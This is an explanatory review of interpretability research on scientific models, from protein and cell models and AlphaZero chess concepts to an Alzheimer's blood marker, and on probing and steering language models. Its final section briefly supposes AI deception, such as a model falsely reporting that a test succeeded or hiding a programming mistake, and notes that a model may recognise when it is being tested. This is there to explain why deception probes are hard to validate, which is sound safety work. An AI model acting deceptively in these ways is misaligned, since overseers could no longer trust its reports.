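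The researchers then trained probes on the features to predict properties of whole proteins and examined the features with the largest weights. The top features for predicting whether a protein ends up in the cell nucleus included features for known signals that direct proteins there. Many of the top features for heat resistance marked particular amino acids, such as glutamine, which is known to be rarer in heat-resistant proteins. A probe can therefore predict heat resistance from little more than a protein's composition. One strong predictor of membrane proteins responded to runs of the amino acid alanine, and its role is unclear. Adams and colleagues say that such features could reflect biased data, faults in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or unknown biology.

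Both studies used smaller models than the one underlying ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to that model.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements for mutations that change a single amino acid. The more positions at which a mutation weakened a feature matched to a known function, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory. The researchers had not used those measurements for training.

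*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* concerns nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat resistance marked known stabilising parts, such as disulfide bonds, but also amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Interpreting each feature still relied heavily on manual analysis by experts.

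### DNA and tissue images

Evo 2 is a DNA language model from the Arc Institute. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on it and associated one feature, number 19746, with prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this association on its own set of genomes. The feature responded clearly to prophages in some genomes, but in others it gave a noisy background signal or responded where there was no prophage.

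The benchmark scores each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The feature averaged 0.636 after the researchers grouped its responses into regions, and a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 averaged 0.680. This is a strong result for one feature that nobody trained to find prophages. But the feature failed in some genomes, which shows that a name based on the clearest examples may not hold everywhere.

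Features from tissue images can be checked more directly, because a pathologist can look at the image patches that activate them. Claye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Le and colleagues, who applied a sparse autoencoder to a pathology model. The interpretable features corresponded to cell and tissue characteristics and to geometric structures.

### An atlas of two cell models

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on these measurements from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on each layer of both models, with *k* set to 32. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of the K562 leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT activations came from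 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells, with a separate activation for each gene in each cell.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers in each activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Active features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Variation in activations reproduced, average | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features with at least one database match | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Range of this share across layers | 45.4–58.6% | 28.7–33.9% |
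| Median specificity in the removal test | 2.36 | 0.98 |

This is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims go further than the evidence. The feature counts mostly reflect the size Kendiukhov chose for each dictionary, which was four times as many features as the layer has numbers. Geneformer's dictionaries had 82,944 features in total, and all but 419 were active. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, but reaches that figure by adding up the active features from 18 separate layers and counting each one as a concept, including the nearly half that have no match.

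Kendiukhov looked for matches between each feature's top 20 genes and five databases, including the Gene Ontology. The top genes for one feature in Geneformer's first layer included CDK1, CDC20 and others involved in cell division. The share of features with a match was highest in the first two layers and lowest in the ninth, then rose and fell again. Kendiukhov interprets this as a progression from molecular machinery to broader cell programmes. In scGPT, the share varied by only about five percentage points, so the pattern may be specific to Geneformer. The paper does not compare the results with those from an untrained network, which would show how many matches arise without learning.

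Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most. Kendiukhov counted a feature as visible if its cosine similarity to one of the top 50 axes in its layer was above 0.7. Using only 50 axes largely guarantees the result, because each layer has about 4,600 features. If every axis had matched a different feature, only 50 features, or 1.1%, would have been visible. Few features can lie close to the same axis, because the features are nearly at right angles to one another. A fairer comparison would use all 1,152 axes and count how many of them match a database entry.

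The removal test is more informative. Kendiukhov took 50 features with many database matches from one of Geneformer's later layers, set each to zero in 200 cells, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The specificity of a feature is

size of the average output change at genes in the named group ÷ size of the average output change at other genes

The median was 2.36, so a typical feature affected its named genes more than twice as much as the others. For 6 of the 50 features, the ratio was above 10. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large effect:

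| Feature | Change at named genes | Change at other genes | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Mitotic spindle | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The first feature has the highest ratio mainly because it had almost no effect on other genes. The second had more than 13 times as much effect on its own genes.

Some specificity was also likely because a feature is named based on the genes where it is most active, and removing it directly changes the activations of those genes. In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the original gene activity and gave every gene the same value instead, so this result is weak evidence about scGPT.

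### Finding the genes that activate a feature

Claye and colleagues (October 2025) also studied scGPT, along with scVI, a smaller cell model. They used one activation per cell rather than per gene, and took their cells from two large collections of immune cells. They also used a better method to choose the genes that describe a feature.

To find which genes affect a feature, the researchers take a cell that activates it strongly and find the most similar cell that doesn't. They copy one gene's value from the inactive cell into the active one and measure how much the feature's activation falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the gene's score is 0.6. They repeat this for every gene and average the scores over ten active cells, each compared with three inactive ones. Replacing the top-scoring genes reduced the features' activation more than replacing genes chosen by the usual method, which compares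 gene activity between groups of cells. The scores identify genes that affect the feature, while a list of strongly activating genes may include some that merely occur alongside them.

An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist could interpret more features than neurons, and an automatic search of the Gene Ontology gave the same ranking. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the expert or the search. The exact shares are uncertain because the test used one expert and 20 features per model.

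The expert and the database search sometimes produced different kinds of names for the same feature. The expert identified one scVI feature as plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, while the search returned "positive regulation of immune response". The search could not return cell types because it covered only the ontology's biological processes.

The features kept most of the information in the original activations. A simple classifier identified seven cell types with 86% accuracy from scGPT's features, compared with 87% from the neurons. Some features recurred when the researchers trained an autoencoder on the second collection of cells, although scGPT's features were less stable than scVI's.

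Just over half of the features that Claye and colleagues studied had an interpretation, while Kendiukhov matched 31% of scGPT's features. The share of named features depends on a study's methods as well as on what the model has learned. One autoencoder described whole cells and the other described single genes, and the two studies chose genes and tested matches differently, so the higher share doesn't mean that one study found more biology.

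### What happens when researchers silence a gene

Copying a gene's value into another cell's data shows what affects a feature in the model, but not whether the model has learned how genes affect each other in living cells. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect these relationships.

The test used data on 100 genes silenced with CRISPRi, a technique that reduces the activity of a chosen gene. Of these genes, 48 produce transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, Kendiukhov fed 20 of the altered cells into Geneformer and looked for features whose values differed clearly from those in normal cells. For the 48 transcription factors, he then checked whether the top genes of the changed features included more of each factor's known targets than expected by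 chance.

Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced changes that matched their known targets, below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success. Without a correction for repeated testing, a 5% threshold could produce two or three matches by chance.

One possible explanation was that the autoencoder had been trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov retrained it on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. At the same layer, 5 of the 48 transcription factors now matched, but none of the original three was among them. This makes it more likely that the matches were due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder.

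The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Retraining on other cells rules out only one fault in the measurement. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some of those targets may not respond in leukaemia cells. Silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left few chances for a match. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 48 transcription factors would pass the same test on the raw gene measurements, without Geneformer. If only a few passed, a low score for the features would be weak evidence about the model.

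Kendiukhov has some independent support from his earlier study of attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different genes. He found that attention reflected which genes are active together and added nothing to simple baselines for predicting regulation.

### Genes that occur together and genes that cause change

A model can learn which genes are active together without learning which one controls the others. Suppose gene R switches on genes P and Q, and neither P nor Q affects the other two:

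| Cell | R | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, R switched on | high | high | high |
| Normal, R switched off | low | low | low |
| Researcher silences R | low | low | low |
| Researcher silences P | high | low | high |

In normal cells, all three genes rise and fall together. A model trained only on such cells can predict any one of them from the other two, and an autoencoder may find a single feature for the whole group. If a database lists the three genes under one process, the feature will match it perfectly. Removing the feature from the model may disrupt the predictions for all three. Only the last two rows show that R is in control, because silencing R lowers the other genes and silencing P does not.

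The database matches in both cell studies therefore support only the claim that the models have organised genes into groups biologists recognise, such as those involved in cell division or immune signalling. These groups are useful for identifying cell types, or for suggesting that an unfamiliar gene belongs to a known process. Group membership alone doesn't show which gene to silence, which a researcher looking for a drug target needs to know.

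Kendiukhov suggests training future models to predict the effects of silencing genes. The training data would include cases like the last two rows of the table, so distinguishing R from P would help the model predict those effects. A test of the new model should give it a normal cell and have it predict the effect of silencing a gene. In Kendiukhov's test, Geneformer received cells in which the effect had already occurred.

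## Turning a model's concepts into human knowledge

If a feature in a cell model matches "DNA repair" in the Gene Ontology, a biologist learns that the model has found something biologists already knew. To learn something new, people need a feature or direction that they can't look up, and they then have to work out what it means and whether it is right. This takes five steps:

1. Extract a direction or feature from the network's activations.
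2. Discard it if people already know the concept.
3. Describe it in words, or collect examples that show it clearly.
4. Test whether people can learn it and use it on new cases.
5. Test whether it is true outside the model, for example with new patients or an experiment.

A study of the chess program AlphaZero worked through the first four steps. A study of a blood test for Alzheimer's disease has begun the fifth.

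### Known concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) searched the trained network for concepts that human players already use. Regressions on the network's activations accurately predicted many of these concepts. Many became predictable at about the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly.

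If AlphaZero developed these concepts without help, it may have developed others that no player has named. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect support from a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in its deeper layers the accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may rely on ideas that people lack, or they may encode the familiar ideas in a form that the test missed.

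### Concept vectors from good and bad plans

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people have not named. A probe needs examples with and without a concept, and nobody can collect these for an unknown concept, so the researchers compared the plans that AlphaZero chose with those it rejected.

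AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore sequences of future moves. For each starting position, Schut and colleagues took the sequence AlphaZero chose and a worse one from the same search. They skipped pairs whose sequences AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

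Let *z*ₜ⁺ be a layer's activation after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* moves of the worse one. The researchers look for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, and *T* is the length of the sequence. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ pushes most entries of *v* to zero, as the L1 penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong in the good plan as in the bad one at every step. The optimisation problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

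Take an invented layer with two numbers and a plan of two moves:

| Move | Preferred plan | Worse plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions without meaning anything, so this example requires *v* times each difference to be at least 1. The first row gives 2*v*₁ ≥ 1, and the second gives 3*v*₁ − *v*₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), so the second number has no effect.

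A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as losing a piece. For these plans, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also narrow down the possible vectors by adding worse sequences that branch off later in the preferred plan.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. They chose layers 19 and 23 because the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions there.

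### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

In a large layer, many vectors can satisfy a few dozen conditions, and some may fit only a single position. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes how the researchers removed such vectors by trying to teach each concept to another network.

The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. It could play chess, but it chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

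Students learned the concept faster from examples of it than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play. The student also improved on random positions, so the examples taught some general chess skill as well as the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A second filter was meant to remove concepts that human games already contain. The researchers calculated the main directions of the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from each set:

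novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce only the 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference between these errors, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts.

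A positive score is fairly weak evidence that a concept is new to people. It means the concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from a sample of human games, but grandmasters might understand an idea that rarely comes up when people play each other. Schut acknowledges that judging novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any new idea resembles a known one, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

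The method doesn't describe the concepts it finds. To get some idea of what they mean, Schut and colleagues used regressions to link them to human concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. One new concept was most strongly linked to "space" and "recapture". But 29% of all possible links were statistically significant, so a link to a familiar term doesn't narrow down the meaning much. The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example.

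### The trial with four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's continuation for the same puzzles. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it.

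Schut reports the scores as percentages. The numbers of puzzles below follow from those percentages and the four puzzles per concept:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

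In one puzzle from the first phase, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then went back to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3, which seems to save a move. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, and in one continuation this lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster's score for this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

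Another concept involved gaining space even when behind in material. In a puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not all the ideas behind it. The grandmaster then rejected the right move in a later puzzle. Schut concludes that the player probably did not learn this concept.

### What the trial can show

All four players improved, but the gain may be less certain than the published statistics suggest. Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches 11 additional puzzles over 13 concepts. But if eight scores rose and two fell, each by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain would still differ from zero, with a *p*-value of about 0.02 at best, but a standard error of 0.12 would make it look almost certain.

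A more serious problem is the lack of a control group, without which we can't tell whether the players learned the 13 concepts or learned to ask what a chess engine would do. The researchers could have shown some players strong AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions, then given everyone the same new puzzles. They made this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. Schut replies that the players already worked extensively with chess engines, and that a more general kind of learning would be valuable too. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the players learned a particular concept from a particular vector.

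The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so they could not have deliberately put the easier ones last. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, some sets could still have been easier by chance. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

Schut fairly calls the trial a proof of concept. Its results make it likely that a few examples that an algorithm selects using a network's activations can help some of the best players in the world find more of AlphaZero's moves. The trial doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it helps them win games.

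### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

In medicine, the right answer depends on the patient, so agreement with the model isn't enough. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an attempt to extract a new medical sign from Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, and test it on other people. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

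Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Patients and controls were well matched for age and sex.

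Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on those. Probes showed that the activations represented both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. To find out which the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

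This gave them a hypothesis they could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were chosen in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data. A simple weighted model used the 11 measures to predict the disease.

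The researchers tested this model on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA, alongside models built from signs that other groups had already proposed:

| Measures used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

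The new patients differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and laboratories may have handled their samples differently. A signal that persists despite these differences is less likely to be specific to one dataset. But the test included only 25 people, so the true AUC for fragment length could be close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap too much to establish that fragment length works better.

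The combined model did no better than chance on data from people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the model detects Alzheimer's specifically, not brain disease in general. The result is some evidence for that, but a model can also fail on new data because the samples were collected differently.

Goodfire says that fragment length might reflect the disease or a confounder, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. For instance, the DNA might have broken down further if patients' blood sat in the laboratory longer than the controls' blood did. Goodfire said larger tests were under way. Pleiades has helped researchers choose which of many possible measurements to study next, but nobody has yet shown that fragment length can diagnose Alzheimer's reliably.

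### Rediscovering what experts already know

A method for finding unknown concepts is hard to evaluate because there are no known answers to check its results against. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether their method could rediscover known concepts without being given the labels. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of DINOv3, a general image model.

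The first test used everyday scenes in which people had labelled every object. For each type of object, the researchers looked for the single feature that best identified the parts of the images showing it. They measured this by average precision, which is 1 if the feature ranks every part showing the object above every other part:

| Method | Average precision | Types of object with a score of at least 0.3 |
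|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% |

They then trained an autoencoder on 56,300 fish images and tested it on 4,600 others in which experts had marked ten body parts. The average precision was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3. Common parts were much easier to recover than rare ones. This makes the method less useful for discovery, since unnoticed traits are probably uncommon or small.

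These tests also make the search easier than it would be in practice. The autoencoder learned without labels, but the researchers used labels to pick the best of its 16,384 features for each body part. A biologist looking for an unknown trait would have no labels for it.

A third test came closer to real discovery. Some subspecies of two butterfly species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, look almost identical because they have evolved to mimic each other. Beattie and colleagues used only the names of the subspecies to rank features by how well they separated each pair:

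selectivity = 2 × |*A* − 0.5|

Here *A* is the share of all possible pairs, with one butterfly from each subspecies, in which the feature is stronger in the butterfly from the first subspecies. If *A* is 90%, the selectivity is 0.8.

For all three pairs of subspecies, the top feature corresponded to a trait that experts already use to tell them apart, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing. Among the top five features, 60% to 100% matched such a trait. One feature also drew attention to a butterfly labelled as the wrong species. This is a practical way to direct an expert's attention to a few promising features. However, the expert who judged the matches was one of the researchers, and the team did not report how often randomly chosen features would have matched a known trait. Beattie and colleagues say they have left finding new traits to future work.

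### Steering a physics model

Researchers can also check whether a model uses a concept by changing the model's activations. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) did this with Walrus, a foundation model that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. They fed it simulations of two contrasting physical behaviours and subtracted one set of activations from the other. By adding this difference to the activations during a prediction, they could make a physical feature appear in or disappear from the predicted simulation.

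They interpret this as evidence that the model has learned general physical principles and not just surface patterns. The experiment shows that the direction affects the prediction, but a model could learn to produce a realistic-looking whirlpool that violates physical laws. A physicist could check this by testing whether the steered prediction still conserves mass and energy. The researchers also chose the two kinds of behaviour in advance, so the experiment tests control over known physics and doesn't by itself add to knowledge of physics.

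### Knowledge or artefact

Models that outperform people may contain knowledge that people lack, which is the reason for trying to extract it. AlphaZero, for example, beats every human player without having learned from people. But Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman performance can also come from computing power alone. Some of AlphaZero's best moves depend on more calculation than a person can do during a game, and no set of examples can teach someone to do that much. A model may also predict well by combining thousands of weak clues that don't form a concept a person could learn.

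Even when researchers find a compact concept, it may be an artefact of the data. This is the main worry about the Alzheimer's signal. Better interpretability methods would not remove it, because even a perfect description of the classifier would still be "fragment length". Testing the classifier on new patients from hospitals with different procedures would be more informative, as would an experiment on how dying brain cells break up their DNA.

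A concept may instead be an artefact of the extraction method. Convex optimisation can return a vector for almost any pair of plans, and a sparse autoencoder always returns a dictionary. Beattie and colleagues note that autoencoder features can change from one training run to the next. To test for this, researchers can repeat the extraction with different starting values, or try it on a network with shuffled weights, as Simon and Zou did with ESM-2. They can also build a simple model from the concept alone, as Goodfire did. If that model works on new cases, the concept is useful regardless of how researchers found it.

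Chess suits this work unusually well because its rules are complete and a strong engine can check a move within minutes. Claims about disease can't be checked this way, and experiments such as Kendiukhov's gene-silencing test can leave it unclear whether the model or the measurement is wrong.

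## Testing and steering named concepts in language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also turn their input into activations, so probes and concept vectors work on them with little change to the mathematics. The inputs and outputs differ, though, and it is much harder to tell whether a concept such as "deception" is really present.

### Text in, text out

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces an activation for every token, and that activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, so no probe could tell the pub from the piece of metal there. Researchers therefore have to decide where to probe. They can use the last token, when the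 model has read everything, or score every token and combine the results.

The output is also harder to test. TCAV measures how a concept affects one class score, such as the score for "melanoma". A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Researchers can calculate how a direction affects the score for "yes", but lying has no single score to measure because a lie can use any words. Most tests therefore change the activations, let the model write, and have a person or another language model judge the text.

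### How researchers train a probe on text

Collecting examples is cheap when a language model can write them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used this approach to compare ways of detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge", they made the examples as follows:

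1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers ordinary instructions and works the bridge into each answer. These are the positive examples.
2. The Gemma model answers other instructions in its usual way. These are the negative examples.
3. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini also writes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might discuss banks that lend money.

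Each concept had 144 training examples. The probe computes a probability from the activation *h* of each token:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*h*·*w*))

If *h*·*w* is 2, the probability *p* is 0.88. Training adjusts *w* to raise *p* for tokens in positive examples and lower it for tokens in negative ones. The labels are crude, since every token in a positive example counts as positive, even "the".

The probes had an average AUC of 0.940 on new examples. A simpler method, which subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one, reached 0.942. But a classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, reached 0.914. Many of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary, so a high AUC is weak evidence that a probe has found anything more abstract.

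Authorship is also a confounder in the examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a probe may partly learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits how much recognising its style can help a probe in the test.

### Concepts without a biopsy

Readers can check whether a text mentions a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list several text collections, including beer and hotel reviews, in which people have labelled the concepts. They warn that such collections severely limit which concepts researchers can find.

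Safety researchers are interested in concepts that have no agreed labels, such as "deception" and "awareness of being tested". Deception is, roughly, trying to make someone believe something the speaker believes is false. A label for deception therefore depends on what the model believes is false, which is a fact about the inside of the network and is what the probe is supposed to reveal. In the melanoma studies, by contrast, a pathologist could establish the diagnosis without consulting the classifier.

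"Awareness of being tested" has the same problem. Researchers can label each prompt as coming from a test or from a real user, but a model may mistake one for the other, so the label doesn't show which the model recognised it as.

A common workaround is to produce the behaviour on demand. Suppose researchers tell a model to lie about capital cities in half of their prompts and to answer truthfully in the rest. In the training examples, an instruction to lie, a false statement and deception always occur together. In other situations they come apart:

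| Text | Instruction to lie | False statement | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive training example | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative training example | no | no | no |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | no |
| True but misleading answer | no | no | yes |
| Unprompted false report that a test succeeded | no | yes | yes |

A probe that detects instructions to lie would be right on every training example, and so would a probe that detects false statements. Of the three new cases, the first probe would be right only on the honest mistake, and the second only on the false report. Held-out examples about capital cities would not reveal either fault, because they contain the same confounders. The ruler beside the mole is also a confounder, but researchers can see it in the photograph. To find the fault in either probe, they would need examples like the last three rows, and people would have to agree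 on how to label them.

### Probes on 113 tasks, and on changed text

Sparse autoencoders might offer a way around confounded examples. If a few of their features correspond to clear concepts, a probe that uses only those features should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main results come from the larger Gemma 2 model.

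For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two groups of examples, then trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the original activations, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe.

They tested whether an autoencoder would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with only the standard methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

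The researchers had expected a larger benefit when data were poor. They tried as few as two training examples, groups of very unequal size, and random errors in up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because an autoencoder reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the activation itself.

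The test most relevant to safety used text that differed from the training examples. In eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language, altered names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, or used harder versions of grammar and logic tests. The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on this text.

To find out why, the researchers examined the features behind some of the failures. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. Of the probe's eight features, a language model judged one for "mentions of living rooms" the most relevant and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments the least. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the test sentences by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a logic task. Irrelevant features therefore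 account for some of the problem, but a relevant feature may also fail to respond when the same idea appears in a different form.

The difference between training and use is larger for a deception probe. Its training examples may be short lies that researchers requested, while the cases that matter could involve a model hiding a mistake during hours of programming. A good score on held-out lies is weak evidence of the probe's accuracy in those cases.

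### Steering

To test whether a language model uses a concept, researchers can steer the model by changing its activations as it writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the concept vector and α sets the strength. If *h* is (1, 2), *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, the new activation is (4, 6). The remaining layers then continue from (4, 6), and the researchers repeat the change at every token. A negative α pushes the text away from the concept. SMILY's "fused glands" slider used the same formula, but it moved a search point and did not change the network's calculation.

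Steering can damage the text. As α grows, a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge may mention the bridge in every sentence and stop answering the question. In AxBench, a stronger push always made the model follow instructions less well. GPT-4o-mini therefore rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and the researchers combined the ratings:

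score = 3 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent paragraph about the bridge scores 0 if it ignores the user's question.

The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others. They compared steering with prompting, in which GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and with fine-tuning on the positive examples. The table shows averages over the four layers:

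| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns small changes to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
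| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. That isn't surprising, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The result means steering needs a use besides controlling the topic, such as providing evidence about how the model works.

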